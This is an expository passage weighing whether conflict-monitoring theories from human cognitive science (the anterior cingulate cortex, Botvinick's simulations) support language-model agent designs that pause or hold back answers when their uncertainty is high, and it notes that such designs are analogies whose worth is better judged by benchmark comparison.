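Experiments on people support parts of these designs. People detect conflict and probably adjust slightly in response. Hardwick's participants made fewer habitual errors when they had more time, so a pause can help if the right response is being prepared but is slower than the habit.

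However, nobody has shown that the brain measures conflict to trigger such a pause. In Botvinick and colleagues' simulations, conflict changes control on the next trial, while He and Feng's system holds back the current answer. The human evidence also doesn't show that entropy in a language model corresponds to conflict in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). He and Feng call their use of the theory an analogy. *PsychoAgent* (2026), a design for language-model agents that weighs emotional impulses against longer-term standards, likewise describes its controller as "ACC-inspired only at the functional level".

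Some evidence suggests that language models already respond to conflict between their own beliefs. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) defines conflict as two competing beliefs that a model holds about equally strongly. When told to prioritize the user, the model adopted a suggested answer in 39 percent of low-conflict cases and 53 percent of high-conflict cases. In a contrasting condition, the rate fell from 11 to 7 percent as conflict rose. Higher conflict therefore went with closer attention to the instruction, as in the theory, but this does not show that the model has anything like a separate conflict monitor.

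An override signal can be useful even if the brain has nothing like it. Comparing He and Feng's controller with random choice, at the same number of slow calls, gives better evidence for the controller than its resemblance to human inhibition does.
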